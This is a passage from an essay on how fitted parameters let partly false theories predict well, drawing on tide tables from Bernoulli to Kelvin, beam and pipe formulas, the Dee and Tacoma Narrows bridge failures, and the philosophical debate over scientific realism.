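The formula also explains Philips's correction. Suppose that the Moon and Sun are both above the equator and a port lies on it. Since cos² *μ* = ½ + ½ cos 2*μ*, the part of the height that changes is ½(*L* cos 2*μ* + *S* cos 2*σ*). If the Moon crosses the meridian at an angle *φ* behind the Sun, then *σ* = *μ* + *φ*, and high water comes when

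tan 2*μ* = −*S* sin 2*φ* / (*L* + *S* cos 2*φ*).

At new and full Moon the right-hand side is zero, so high water coincides with the Moon's passage. The Sun makes high water come early in the week after each, and late in the following week. Bernoulli took *L*/*S* to be 2.5, based on French observations. The angle *μ* then reaches at most 11.8°, which the Earth turns through in 47 minutes. The lag therefore varies by 94 minutes in all, compared with the 90 minutes Philips had found.

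The theory is badly wrong about the ocean. At London's latitude, with the Moon and Sun above the equator, it gives a spring tide with a range of 30 cm. Shankland's *Tide Gauges in the Port of London* gives the real range as 22 feet, or 6.7 metres. The theory also puts high water under the Moon at new and full Moon, but at London it comes hours later. The sea cannot move fast enough to take up the balanced shape. The point beneath the Moon travels along the equator at about 450 metres a second, but a long wave in an ocean 4 km deep travels at only about 200. The ocean would have to be about 20 km deep for the wave to keep up.

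Bernoulli's formula still gives the correct rhythm of the tides despite these errors, because the sea rises and falls at the same rhythm as the pull of the Moon and Sun. Coasts and depths change how high the water rises and how late it arrives, but a table maker can measure both effects at the port and put them into the formula as fitted parameters.

### The Holdens' tables for Liverpool

Richard and George Holden made tide tables for Liverpool, which *Tide and Time* dates to 1770. William Hutchinson, the port's dockmaster, gave them about four years of his records of the times and heights of high water. According to Woodworth, the Holdens adjusted Bernoulli's general table for the port's average tidal range, the relative strength of its lunar and solar tides, and the delay of a day or two between new or full Moon and the highest tide. They also needed the port's usual lag.

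These tables appeared more than eighty years after Newton published his theory of gravitation, and their method depended on it. They show that a partly false theory can give good predictions when its users fit a few numbers to local observations.

The Holden family kept their method secret for many years. In *On the Empirical Laws of the Tides in the Port of London* (1834), the Cambridge scholar William Whewell called their tables "remarkably exact", but complained that the people who published tide tables had "no theoretical views on the subject". He suspected that the publishers' methods came from Bernoulli, and in 2002 Woodworth showed that the Holdens' method did.

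Lubbock, a banker who worked on the tides with Whewell, made the fitting public. In *The Bakerian Lecture* on the tides at London, he reported that nineteen years of observations generally agreed with Bernoulli's theory. His later paper shows how few numbers a port needs. From Hutchinson's records he found that the lag at Liverpool differed by 81.5 minutes between days when the Moon crossed the meridian at 3 o'clock and days when it crossed at 9. By the formula above, this makes the solar tide 0.371 of the lunar one. Two more fitted parameters, a base level of 7.46 feet and a lunar tide of 7.44 feet, give the heights at high water:

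- At springs, 7.46 + 1.371 × 7.44 = 17.7 feet.
- At neaps, 7.46 + 0.629 × 7.44 = 12.1 feet.

For London, Lubbock's *Discussion of Tide Observations Made at Liverpool* (1835) gives the average error of his predicted times as about ten minutes.

Whewell tested the theory behind the formula by comparing ports. If the equilibrium theory were true, the ratio *L*/*S* would be the same everywhere, because it would depend only on the masses and distances of the Moon and Sun. The total variation of the lag over half a month would therefore also be the same everywhere. The table gives his figures for this variation at five ports and the ratio each implies.

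| Port | Variation of the lag | Implied *L*/*S* |
|---|---|---|
| Plymouth | 1 h 36 min | 2.5 |
| Sheerness | 1 h 29 min | 2.6 |
| London | 1 h 28 min | 2.7 |
| Portsmouth | 1 h 21 min | 2.9 |
| Brest | 1 h 19 min | 3.0 |
| Equilibrium theory, modern masses | 1 h 49 min | 2.2 |

Whewell thought the differences were too large to be accidents. The ratio was a fitted parameter like the others, although it looked like a fact about the Moon and Sun.

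### Unequal tides in Europe and abroad

European sailors of the eighteenth century described the tide at a port with two numbers, its rise and its lag at new and full Moon. This suited coasts where the two high waters of a day are nearly equal, but not the coast of Queensland, where they differ in height. James Cook was exploring that coast in June 1770 when his ship, the *Endeavour*, struck a reef one night near high water. The next morning's high water was too low to float the ship, and it came off on the higher tide the following night. Woodworth reports that this daily difference in high waters, called the diurnal inequality, puzzled Cook and contributed to the near loss of the ship.

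The equilibrium theory implies a diurnal inequality, a difference in height between the day's two high waters. When the Moon is south of the equator, one bulge of water is centred south of the equator and the other north of it, so most ports pass closer to the top of one than of the other. At 15° south, near Cook's reef, a Moon 20° south would produce high waters 36 cm and 18 cm above the average level. But the theory also predicts a larger inequality at London, where the high waters are nearly equal. With the Moon 20° north, one would be 21 cm above the average level and the other 13 cm below it.

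Tables for European ports worked because their makers had fitted the twice-daily tide, which dominates there, and mostly ignored the daily one. Using them as a guide to other coasts was extrapolation. Ancient writers had already described once-a-day tides in the Persian Gulf, and in 1678 Francis Davenport of the East India Company reported the same pattern in the Gulf of Tonkin. Even at Liverpool, where the difference between day and night tides was small, the Holdens corrected for it.

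The daily tide also caused problems for Lubbock's method, which the British Admiralty used from the 1830s. Woodworth (2020), in *Tide prediction machines at the Liverpool Tidal Institute*, notes that the method worked well where tides are mainly twice-daily but was less suitable for the coasts of India and Australia, where the daily part is larger. It also needed many years of records, which few distant ports had. Warburg (1919), in *The Admiralty Tide Tables and North Sea Tidal Predictions*, calls the omission of the daily tide the method's main defect and reports that an attempt to add a correction in about 1870 had little success. A correction is hard to add because the daily tide has its own lag. Lubbock had found that the inequality between the day's two tides at Liverpool followed the Moon's position about four days earlier, and that the higher tide at Liverpool was generally the lower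 one when it reached London.

Oceanographers now describe any tide as a sum of simple waves called constituents, each with a fixed period. These are the four main ones at Venice, with the amplitudes that Woodworth quotes:

| Constituent | Main cause | Period | Amplitude at Venice |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2 | Moon, twice daily | 12.42 hours | 23 cm |
| S2 | Sun, twice daily | 12.00 hours | 13 cm |
| K1 | Moon and Sun, daily | 23.93 hours | 16 cm |
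| O1 | Moon, daily | 25.82 hours | 5 cm |

The ratio of daily to twice-daily tides is (16 + 5)/(23 + 13) = 21/36 = 0.58. A tide with this ratio still usually has two high waters a day, but they can be very unequal. At neaps, when the solar tide partly cancels the lunar one, the twice-daily part shrinks to 23 − 13 = 10 cm, and the daily part can be twice that. This may be why Galileo, who knew Venice, doubted that most places have two tides a day.

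### Kelvin's sum of cosines

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace replaced the model of a balanced ocean with one of a moving ocean. In 1775 and 1776 he published equations for how water flows on a rotating Earth under the pull of the Moon and Sun. They treat the tide as a wave, so high water need not lie under the Moon. Leonhard Euler, another of the 1740 prizewinners, had already shown that the horizontal part of the pull is what moves the water.

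Laplace's equations did not immediately produce better tables. To solve them, he had to assume that water of uniform depth covers the whole globe, which Whewell pointed out is as far from the facts as Bernoulli's assumption. Nobody could calculate how the Atlantic, with its real coasts and sea floor, would respond. But Laplace also recognised that the tide consists of partial tides, each following the cosine of a steadily growing angle. That made it possible to predict the tide at a port without solving the equations for the ocean.

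William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, made this into a practical method in about 1867. The harmonic method gives the height of the tide at time *t* as

height = *h*₁ cos(*ω*₁*t* − *g*₁) + *h*₂ cos(*ω*₂*t* − *g*₂) + *h*₃ cos(*ω*₃*t* − *g*₃) + …,

measured from the average level. There is one term for each constituent, with an amplitude *h*, a lag *g* and an angular speed *ω*, which is 360° divided by the period.

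The speeds come from astronomy and are the same at every port. M2's period is half the time between the Moon's passages over the meridian, and S2's is half a day. The two waves come into step every 14.8 days, which produces the cycle of springs and neaps. K1 and O1 come into step every 13.7 days, as the Moon reaches its farthest point north or south of the equator. The amplitudes and lags depend on the shape of the sea, so analysts fit them to a tide gauge's record for each port. They need a year of readings or less because they already know the periods.

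In Bernoulli's theory, the size of a port's lunar tide determined the size of its solar and daily tides. The harmonic method drops this assumption and gives each of these constituents its own amplitude and lag, so the same formula can represent the tides of Liverpool, Venice and the Gulf of Tonkin.

The sum of cosines used to predict tides is mathematically similar to Ptolemy's astronomy. NOAA's *History of Tidal Analysis and Prediction* traces the idea back to Eudoxus, who explained the planets' irregular paths by combining uniform circular motions. The periods of the tidal cosines come from the known motions of the Moon and Sun, and nobody thinks each cosine represents a separate object in the sea. If the periods could be chosen freely, a sum with enough terms could fit almost any record, just as enough epicycles can fit almost any path.

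Adding up the terms by hand for every hour of a year was too much work, so Kelvin had a machine built in 1872–73. Each constituent had a turning crank that moved a pulley up and down, and a single band running over all the pulleys added their movements. The first machine handled 10 constituents. The largest, in Germany, weighed seven tonnes and handled 62. To make a table, operators usually ran a machine twice, first to find the times of high and low water and then the heights at those times.

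### Shallow ports and present-day prediction

A better theory did not always give better predictions. During the First World War, the Admiralty needed tides for the German ports of Wilhelmshaven, Cuxhaven and Heligoland, and at first calculated them by the harmonic method. According to a German notice to mariners, the errors at Wilhelmshaven were as large as 45 minutes. Warburg, who ran the Admiralty's tidal work, got better results with a non-harmonic method that fitted times and heights separately. He noted that most of the ports where the harmonic method had succeeded had deep-water approaches. In shallow water, friction and the changing depth distort the tidal wave, so the simple astronomical constituents no longer describe it well.

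Warburg also compared the harmonic method with his own at British ports in the summers of 1917 and 1918. He counted a predicted time as correct if it was within ten minutes and a height if it was within a tenth of the tide's range. With the harmonic method, 90% of predictions were correct at Liverpool and 91% at Immingham. With his method, 95% were correct on the River Tees and 98% on the Tyne. These results do not prove that either method was better, because he tested them at different ports. He admitted that his method became less accurate as the daily tide grew and was useless where there was only one tide a day.

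A fitted parameter can also go out of date when the port changes. In 1835 Lubbock's predictions for London were off in the same direction by an average of nine minutes, and he suspected that the removal of old London Bridge had altered the tide. A century later, after the port had dredged about 55 million cubic yards from the river bed, Shankland reported that the port's staff often had to adjust their figures to keep predictions accurate. They eventually moved the port's reference point from London Bridge to Southend, near the open sea, where the tide was less disturbed.

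Port predictions still use the harmonic method. In the United States, electronic computers replaced tide-predicting machines in 1966, and NOAA now uses desktop computers to make predictions for places with enough observations. The tables include the average effect of the seasons but not the day's weather, so forecasters add the effects of wind and pressure separately. Lubbock found that when the barometer at Liverpool fell by 0.91 inches, the tide rose by about 10 inches.

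For the open ocean, where there are few gauges, scientists use computer models of moving water, an approach that began with Laplace's equations. Satellites that measure sea height have greatly improved these models since the 1990s. Woodworth reports that tides in coastal waters and at high latitudes are still less well understood.

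## Engineering formulas and the range they were fitted to

British tidal methods failed on coasts unlike those they were fitted to. Engineering formulas have the same weakness, but the reasons they fail vary. Galileo's theory of how beams break rested on a false mechanism, and the Hazen–Williams formula for water pipes contains no mechanism. The designers of the Dee Bridge, which fell in 1847, and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which fell in 1940, used theories that were sound for the loads they covered but left out other ways a bridge can fail.

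### Three theories of a breaking beam

In 1638 Galileo published a theory of how much weight will break a beam that sticks out from a wall. According to Whewell, a visit to the arsenal and dockyards of Venice led Galileo to the problem. The weight's turning effect at the wall, called the bending moment, is its force times its distance from the wall. A force of 10 kilonewtons (about the weight of a tonne) acting 3 metres from the wall produces a moment of 30 kilonewton-metres (kN·m).

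Suppose that the beam has width *b* and depth *h*, and that its material tears under a pull of *σ* per unit of area. The largest moment the beam can resist depends on how the forces inside it are arranged:

- Galileo assumed, as Kiel University's *Galileo Galilei* explains, that the beam turns about its lower edge and pulls back equally hard over its whole section. The total pull is *σbh*, acting on average *h*/2 above the edge, so the strength is *σbh*²/2.
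- Edme Mariotte, a French physicist, corrected this later in the century. Fibres farther from the lower edge stretch more, so the pull rises from zero at the bottom to *σ* at the top. The total is *σbh*/2, acting 2*h*/3 above the edge, which gives *σbh*²/3.
- In elastic theory, the upper half of the beam stretches and the lower half shortens. The layer between them, the neutral axis, does neither. Each half exerts a force of *σbh*/4, and the two forces act 2*h*/3 apart, which gives *σbh*²/6.

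The table shows the strengths, in kN·m, of two beams 0.1 metres wide whose material tears at 40 megapascals (40 million newtons per square metre).

| Theory | 0.2 m deep | 0.4 m deep |
|---|---|---|
| Galileo | 80 | 320 |
| Mariotte | 53 | 213 |
| Elastic theory | 27 | 107 |

Galileo's figures are three times those of elastic theory, but doubling the depth quadruples the strength in every row. All the theories assume that the material fails at a fixed force per unit of area and that the pattern of forces keeps its shape as the section grows, so the total force grows with *bh* and its leverage with *h*. A builder who broke one rectangular beam and scaled up from the result would therefore be right under any of the theories, because the test supplies the coefficient, the only part of the formula on which they disagree.

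Galileo could even explain correctly why large structures are fragile. According to the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC 2006), he opened his book with ships and obelisks that broke up although their builders had copied the proportions of smaller, successful ones. Doubling every dimension of a beam multiplies *bh*² by 8. The beam's weight also grows 8 times but acts twice as far out, so the moment it produces grows 16 times.

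The scaling rule fails when the builder changes the shape of the cross-section. An I-beam of the same outer size, 0.1 by 0.2 metres, contains 28% as much material as the solid beam if its horizontal flanges are 20 millimetres thick and its vertical web is 10 millimetres thick. Galileo's theory predicts 28% of the strength, because it depends only on the area and average height of the material. Elastic theory predicts 54%, because the flanges lie where the forces are greatest. A builder who had set the coefficient from solid beams would expect the I-beam to be about half as strong as it is.

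That error is on the safe side, but others are not. Galileo assumed that the beam pivots at its lower flange, so in his theory cutting that flange off reduces the I-beam's strength by only 16%, while in elastic theory the loss is at least 41%.

### When the better theory predicted worse

A correct account of how a beam bends did not always help engineers predict its strength. According to Newton Excel Bach's *The history of the theory of beam bending* (2008), Leonardo da Vinci correctly described the stretching and shortening of a bent beam in the 1490s but gave no way to calculate its strength. When Antoine Parent obtained the coefficient of 1/6 in the early eighteenth century, it did not match the tests. Newton Excel Bach quotes the engineer Jacques Heyman as saying that 1/2 might be better for stone and 1/3 for wood, while 1/6 seemed useless for predicting fracture.

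In Barlow's experiments on cast iron, Mariotte's formula predicted the strength of bent bars better than elastic theory did. Barlow reported in *On the Existence of an Element of Strength in Beams* (1855) that his iron tore under a direct pull of 18,750 pounds per square inch. Solid bars of the same iron, when bent, broke as if their strength were 41,709 pounds, or 2.2 times as much. The coefficient that fits these bars is therefore 2.2/6, or 0.37. Mariotte's 1/3 is 10% too low, while elastic theory's 1/6 is 55% too low. Yet Barlow had also measured where cast-iron beams stretch and shorten, and he found the neutral axis in the middle, even at about three-quarters of the breaking load, which contradicts Mariotte's mechanism.

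Barlow thought that neighbouring fibres held one another back, and he added a term for this that grew with how far the beam bent. With the term fitted to the solid bars, his rule gives the breaking stress of three sets of open girders to within 4%. But his explanation was mistaken. Engineers now attribute most of the extra strength to the way cast iron stretches as it nears breaking. Its outermost layers stretch further without pulling much harder, and the layers inside take up more of the load.

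### A pipe formula without a mechanism

In 1905 two American engineers, Allen Hazen and Gardner Williams, published a formula for water flowing through a full pipe. In metric units it is

*V* = 0.849 *C* *R*^0.63 *S*^0.54.

*V* is the water's average speed and *R* is a quarter of the pipe's diameter. *S* is the head lost to friction per metre of pipe, where head is pressure expressed as a height of water. *C* represents the smoothness of the wall, and is about 130 for new cast iron. Hazen and Williams chose the exponents to fit measurements of water at ordinary temperatures, in pipes and at speeds typical of waterworks. They did not derive them from physics, and the formula does not explain why water loses pressure. Textbooks advise using it only for water, at less than about 3 metres a second, and not in very narrow pipes.

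The Darcy–Weisbach equation starts from a balance of forces, as Bentley's *Exactly how bad is the Hazen-Williams head loss equation* explains. In steady flow, the pressure pushing the fluid along a level pipe must equal the drag of the wall. The head lost over a length *L* of pipe with diameter *D* is

*h* = *f* (*L*/*D*) *V*²/2*g*,

where *g* is the acceleration of gravity. The friction factor *f* depends on the roughness of the wall relative to the diameter and on the Reynolds number, *VD*/*ν*, where *ν* is the fluid's viscosity divided by its density. In slow, orderly flow, *f* is 64 divided by the Reynolds number, which follows from theory. In turbulent flow, engineers usually calculate *f* from the Colebrook–White formula, which its makers fitted to experiments. The Darcy–Weisbach method therefore also relies on fitted parameters. But the Reynolds number combines speed, size and viscosity,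 so measurements on water in one pipe can apply to oil in another.

In *Limitations and Proper Use of the Hazen-Williams Equation*, Liou (1998) used old experimental data to show that *C*, which should be constant for a given pipe wall, depends strongly on the Reynolds number and the pipe's size. The table compares the two formulas to estimate the resulting errors for a wall with bumps of about 0.25 millimetres, keeping *C* at 130. Losses are in metres of head per kilometre.

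| Flow | Hazen–Williams | Darcy–Weisbach | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, 30 cm pipe, 1 m/s | 3.4 | 3.4 | none |
| Water, 30 cm pipe, 3 m/s | 25.8 | 29.3 | −12% |
| Water, 30 cm pipe, 0.1 m/s | 0.0475 | 0.0435 | +9% |
| Water, 2.5 cm pipe, 1 m/s | 61 | 82 | −25% |
| Oil 200 times as viscous, 30 cm pipe, 1 m/s | 3.4 | 7.2 | −53% |

The Hazen–Williams formula works in the middle of its range because its exponent is a good compromise. Friction loss is proportional to the speed in slow, orderly flow and to the square of the speed in very turbulent flow through a rough pipe. The formula uses a fixed exponent of 1.85, which suits the conditions in many water mains. It has no term for viscosity, so it gives the same loss for oil as for water.

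Bentley, a software company, says that university textbooks may leave out the Hazen–Williams formula while water utilities and consultants still use it. One reason, according to LMNO Engineering, is that the formula's coefficient *C* does not change with speed or diameter, so an engineer can solve directly for either. In the Darcy–Weisbach equation, the friction factor *f* depends on the speed the engineer is trying to find, so the engineer has to repeat the calculation several times. Rules can also keep a formula in use. Pipe Flow, which sells a rival method, mentions an old American fire-safety standard that requires Hazen–Williams for sprinkler systems.

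Engineers also have a good technical excuse. Nobody knows the exact state of the inside of an old water main, and if *C* has fallen from 130 to 100, the loss is 63% higher, a bigger difference than any of the errors for water in the table. An engineer who measures *C* in a network and uses it at similar flows in the same pipes will get good predictions. The risk comes from taking *C* from reference tables, because, as Liou notes, many textbooks and software manuals list it by the pipe's material, age and condition without giving the range in which those values hold.

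### Hodgkinson's formula and the Dee Bridge

In the 1820s the engineer Thomas Tredgold assumed that cast iron resists stretching and squeezing equally well, and recommended beams with equal flanges at top and bottom. Eaton Hodgkinson, a Manchester mathematician, doubted this and broke a series of beams to test it. According to an 1830 newspaper reprinted in Grace's Guide's *Eaton Hodgkinson*, Tredgold's beams broke under about one-eleventh less weight than the usual pattern, while beams with a bottom flange six times as large as the top one carried about three-tenths more. Cast iron is several times stronger when squeezed than when stretched, so the bottom flange, which is stretched, needs most of the metal.

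From such tests Hodgkinson obtained a formula for the weight, in tons, that breaks a beam when hung from its middle:

*W* = 26*ad*/*l*,

where *a* is the area of the bottom flange, *d* the beam's depth and *l* its span, all in inches. The form of the equation has a mechanical basis. If the flange can pull with a force *σa*, with a leverage of about *d*, then balancing moments gives *W* = 4*σad*/*l*. The 26 is a fitted parameter and corresponds to a tensile strength of 6.5 tons per square inch. Tate, in *On the Strength of Materials* (1850), considered the formula accurate enough for beams not very different in form from those that Hodgkinson had tested.

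An early use was in 26-foot beams for a railway bridge in Manchester. Robert Stephenson's bridge over the River Dee at Chester, finished in 1846, had spans of 98 feet. Each girder was made of three castings bolted end to end and strengthened by wrought-iron rods along its sides. Velez (2013) reports in *Design Complacency* that Stephenson's formula came from tests on much shorter girders and that the spans were nearly 10 feet longer than any earlier ones of the type. The cast iron alone had a safety factor of about 1.5, meaning it should have broken at about one and a half times its working load. Stephenson expected the rods to raise the safety factor but could not calculate by how much.

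On 24 May 1847 Robert Stephenson had five inches of stone ballast spread on the deck of the Dee bridge to protect its timber from sparks. That evening a girder broke under a train and five people died. At the inquest, the engineer Henry Robertson applied Hodgkinson's formula. Grace's Guide's *Dee Railway Bridge* reprints his evidence, which gives the safe load for a pair of girders as 37 tons at mid-span, about a third of the breaking load. The platform and an engine came to nearly 42 tons, and the ballast added 12½. The total, not counting the weight of the girders, was far above the safe limit but only about half the breaking load. Robertson attributed much of the difference to vibration and the pounding of the engine.

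Engineers have disagreed about the cause ever since:

- Stephenson maintained that the train had left the rails and struck the girder sideways. The engineer Joseph Locke supported him, as Hansard's *Railway accidents* records, but eyewitnesses contradicted this account and the jury rejected it.
- The government's investigators concluded that heavy loads, repeated many times, weaken cast iron. Engineers now call this fatigue.
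- The rods ran up to brackets above the girder's top. When a train tightened them, they bent the girder further instead of relieving it.
- The deck rested only on the inner edge of each girder's bottom flange, so a train twisted the girder as well as bending it. Many modern writers think that the girder buckled sideways.
- Peter Lewis, a specialist in how materials fail, has suggested that a fatigue crack started at a decorative moulding whose sharp corners concentrated the stress.

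Henry Petroski, an engineer who wrote widely on structural failures, calls such analyses "hypotheses heaped on hypotheses". In *Why Things Break* (2007), he points out that parts of the girder were lost in the river, so nobody can now settle the matter. But every explanation on the list except Stephenson's derailment involves something Hodgkinson's formula leaves out. The formula covers a steady weight that bends a straight girder downwards, and has no term for twisting, repeated loading or badly placed rods.

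### Wind at Tacoma Narrows

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State had one of the longest spans in the world and an unusually slender deck. Brady, in *The 30-year failure cycle*, puts the span at 72 times the deck's width, more than double the ratio for New York's George Washington Bridge. The deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington. The bridge's designer, Leon Moisseiff, was a leading user of deflection theory, a method for calculating how the cables and deck of a suspension bridge share a load. When traffic pushes part of the deck down, the cables change shape, and their tension pulls the deck back. Moisseiff and others concluded that a long deck needs little stiffness of its own, which is correct for traffic and steady wind.

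In November 1940 the bridge twisted itself apart in a wind of 42 miles an hour. Wind pressure grows with the square of the speed, so a steady wind of 42 miles an hour pushes less than a fifth as hard as one of 100. The danger came from forces that the deck's own motion produced. A simplified equation for the angle *θ* through which the deck twists is

*Jθ*″ + (*c* − *aU*)*θ*′ + *kθ* = 0.

Here *J* measures how hard it is to start the deck turning, *k* is the deck's stiffness, and *c* is the friction that damps its motion. *U* is the wind speed, and *a* depends on the deck's shape. A twisting deck changes the airflow around it, and on a deck shaped like Tacoma's, the air then pushes in the direction the deck is already turning. Below the speed *U* = *c*/*a*, friction removes more energy than the wind supplies, and a disturbance dies away. Above it, each twist is larger than the last. A static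 calculation includes *k* but neither *c* nor *a*, so it cannot show that this speed exists.

Engineers had once known that wind could set a suspension bridge moving. John Roebling, the designer of the Brooklyn Bridge, studied earlier collapses and added stiffening trusses and diagonal stays. Petroski recounts in American Scientist (2004) that later designers thought the stays redundant and made decks ever narrower and shallower. By the late 1930s, several new bridges were moving in the wind. Brady mentions small undulations on the Golden Gate Bridge and potentially destructive ones on the Thousand Islands Bridge. The official investigation still found that Moisseiff had followed the accepted practice of the day.

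### How a neglected effect takes over

In 1977 the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents. They singled out the Dee and Tacoma Narrows bridges, the Tay Bridge in Scotland (1879), the Quebec Bridge in Canada (1907) and the steel box-girder bridges that fell around 1970. In their view, the designers of these bridges had provided the strength that accepted methods required, but had unknowingly introduced "a new type of behaviour". An effect that was unimportant in early examples of a design became decisive as later examples grew larger, while designers forgot the method's assumptions and the limits of its validity.

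A hypothetical girder shows how this can happen. For a fixed cross-section, the load that breaks it by bending is inversely proportional to the span, as in Hodgkinson's formula. The load that makes it buckle sideways is inversely proportional to the square of the span. In this example, the bending load at 30 feet is 60 tons and the buckling load is 150 tons.

| Span | Breaks by bending at | Buckles sideways at |
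|---|---|---|
| 30 feet | 60 tons | 150 tons |
| 60 feet | 30 tons | 37.5 tons |
| 90 feet | 20 tons | 16.7 tons |

An engineer who tested girders of 30 and 60 feet would find the bending formula exactly right, but could not tell from those results that a 90-foot girder fails in a different way and at a lower load.

Petroski adds that success encourages the extension. In *Success syndrome*, he describes the Dee Bridge as less rigid than its predecessors, with a lower safety factor, which allowed a previously harmless failure mode to dominate. The government inspector disliked this type of construction but virtually admitted that he had approved the bridge because so many similar ones seemed to be standing safely.

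### Five cases and a missed forecast

Sibly and Walker base their argument on five episodes. Tacoma Narrows supports it best, because the neglected effect is known and the warnings are on record. The Dee Bridge supports it if its girder twisted or buckled, which is likely but unproven.

The Tay Bridge fits the thesis poorly, because none of its spans was longer than was usual at the time. Its designer, Thomas Bouch, allowed for far too little wind, according to American Scientist, and the chairman of the inquiry called the bridge badly designed, built and maintained. The Quebec Bridge would have had the longest cantilever span in the world, which suits the thesis, but an inquiry found that its builders were disorganised and that its chief engineer never visited the site. The box-girder bridges had no long record of success to make anyone complacent. Firth's *Learning from history* describes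 them as a relatively new technology that had developed rapidly in the 1960s.

Sibly and Walker chose bridges that had collapsed, so their cases could not show how often engineers extend a design and succeed. Pole, in *Life of Robert Stephenson*, cites Stephenson's estimate that Britain had built at least 25,000 railway bridges by 1856. Many must have been a little longer or lighter than earlier ones. Without a count of how many of those stood, nobody can estimate the risk of extending a design.

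The five dates are also about 30 years apart, and Sibly and Walker wondered whether knowledge was being lost between generations of engineers. They offered the interval only as a point for discussion, but Petroski later used it to forecast a major failure around 2000, most likely of a cable-stayed bridge. No such bridge fell, but he counted two footbridges, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London, which opened in 1999 and 2000 and had to close because they swayed so much. After a bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, he told Discover that this date might still be in the range, though he later decided that the cause, undersized connecting plates, did not fit. Four roughly equal intervals are weak evidence for a cycle, and a forecast is very hard to refute if it can be met by a different kind of bridge, a different kind of failure or a date seven years late.

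The footbridges support the idea of a neglected effect, whatever their dates. People push slightly sideways as they walk, at half the rate of their steps. Designers had ignored this force because earlier footbridges did not respond to it, but it moved the long, light spans in Paris and London. When those spans began to move, people adjusted their steps to keep their balance and pushed in time with the motion.

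### What safety factors and load tests protect against

Robertson told the inquest that engineers normally allowed a girder to carry a third or a quarter of its breaking load. Chest of Books' *How To Compute The Dimensions And Form Of A Girder Or Beam*, an old handbook, allowed cast iron at most a fifth, and less where there was vibration. Such a margin covers poor castings, heavier trains and moderate errors in the formula.

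A safety factor can also cover an effect that the formula leaves out, but only up to a point. At spans over 75 feet, the invented girder buckles before it breaks. If designers allow only a third of the calculated load, they can build spans of up to 225 feet and no permitted load will buckle the girder. Every shorter bridge stands and seems to confirm the formula. If designers respond to this record by halving the safety factor to 1.5, the limit drops to about 112 feet, but their calculations don't show this.

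Fatigue reduces the margin by weakening the metal over time. Velez reports that the royal commission set up after the Dee disaster found cast iron generally strong under stationary loads but liable to fail after fewer than 900 repetitions of a moving load. Fairbairn, in *Experiments to determine the effect of Impact, Vibratory Action* (1864), still treated the number of repetitions that iron could survive as an open question. Extra static strength would have helped little against the motion at Tacoma Narrows. Once the wind supplies more energy than friction removes, the twisting grows until the airflow changes or something breaks.

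A load test shows that a structure can carry a particular load, applied in a particular way, on the day of the test. The Dee Bridge passed a test with three coupled trains weighing about 90 tons, far more than its daily traffic, but this could not reveal slow damage from months of use. The foundry had also tested the girders, but with the load spread evenly across the flanges instead of on one side. Before the Passerelle Solferino opened, it passed a test in which 150 people danced on it to a beat chosen to expose dangerous vibration, but it swayed on opening day as people walked on it.

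Tests are more useful when engineers continue them until something breaks. For the Britannia Bridge in Wales, Stephenson planned to run trains through wrought-iron tubes with spans of about 450 feet, which went much further beyond earlier practice than the Dee bridge had. William Fairbairn, a Manchester engineer, built a model tube with a 75-foot span and loaded it until it failed, then strengthened the part that had given way and loaded it again. Experiments had shown that thin iron plates crumple when compressed, which Hodgkinson's formula does not cover, so the engineers designed the top of the tube as a set of hollow cells.

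Fairbairn also checked the formula's constant in *An account of the construction of the Britannia and Conway tubular bridges*. The formula for cast iron predicted that the model would break at 20 tons, but the model carried 56.3, so he raised the constant from 26 to 73. According to the figures Tate prints, later tests with a heavier bottom showed that the new constant was 15 to 18% too high.

The model tube weighed about 5 tons. Half of that weight, treated as a load at the centre, was 4% of what the tube could bear. A tube six times as large in every dimension is 36 times as strong but 216 times as heavy, so that share rises to 26%. Fairbairn and his colleagues could allow for this because they knew that strength and weight grow at different rates. The Britannia Bridge opened in 1850 and carried trains until a fire damaged it in 1970.

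## Does predictive success show that a theory is true?

Fairbairn and his colleagues knew which parts of their formula came from mechanics and which from tests. Philosophers of science ask a similar question about whole theories: whether successful predictions make a theory's account of the mechanism likely to be true, and if so, whether that applies to all of the account or only some of it. Clavius argued that successful eclipse predictions showed epicycles were real, long before the modern debate took shape around 1980.

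### The no-miracles argument

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Realism here is the view that successful theories are at least roughly true, including their claims about things nobody can observe directly. The philosopher John Worrall gives the usual example. If nothing like an electron exists, how could theories about electrons have predicted so much of what physicists see in particle accelerators?

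Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, set out the argument in order to attack it. Slightly shortened, it runs:

Some philosophers argue that because scientific theories are successful, they are probably approximately true and the things they describe probably exist. They reason that theories will usually be successful if they are approximately true, and also if the things they describe exist.

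The argument that a theory is true because it predicts well is an inference to the best explanation. Someone who sees a wet street at dawn concludes that it rained, but would have to reconsider on learning that a street-cleaning lorry had passed. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how weak the rival explanations are.

In 1980, Bas van Fraassen proposed a rival explanation of scientific success, modelled on natural selection, in which scientists drop theories that fail, so the ones they still hold are successful. Pizzochero (2025), in *Two Wrongs Make One Right*, cites Jarrett Leplin's reply that this explains why scientists have successful theories, but not why any particular theory succeeds. A choir that admits only good singers will sound good, but its auditions don't explain why any of them can sing. The reply is most convincing for novel predictions, which are successful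 predictions of something nobody used in building the theory. Scientists cannot have selected a theory for correctly predicting things they had not yet observed.

### Laudan's reply

Laudan accepts that science is successful but rejects the other two premises and the conclusion. A theory can describe real things and still fail, as eighteenth-century atomism did and Alfred Wegener's theory of drifting continents did for some thirty years. The link between approximate truth and success is also unproven, because no realist has defined approximate truth in a way that makes success follow from it. If approximate truth means having more true consequences than false ones, for example, an approximately true theory could still fail every test tried so far. Elastic theory is a practical example of the problem, since it described a bending beam correctly but predicted its breaking load badly.

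His best-known objection is to the conclusion. He lists a dozen once-successful theories whose central objects do not exist, including those of the crystalline spheres, phlogiston, caloric and the ether, a medium that physicists thought carried light. He writes that for every successful theory about real things, one could find half a dozen like these.

Some of his examples are weak. The theory that four bodily humours cause disease made no precise predictions, so its failure is little evidence against realism. The ether is a much stronger example. Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light, which assumed an ether, implied that the shadow of a round disc should have a bright spot at its centre. Nobody expected the spot, but an experiment confirmed it.

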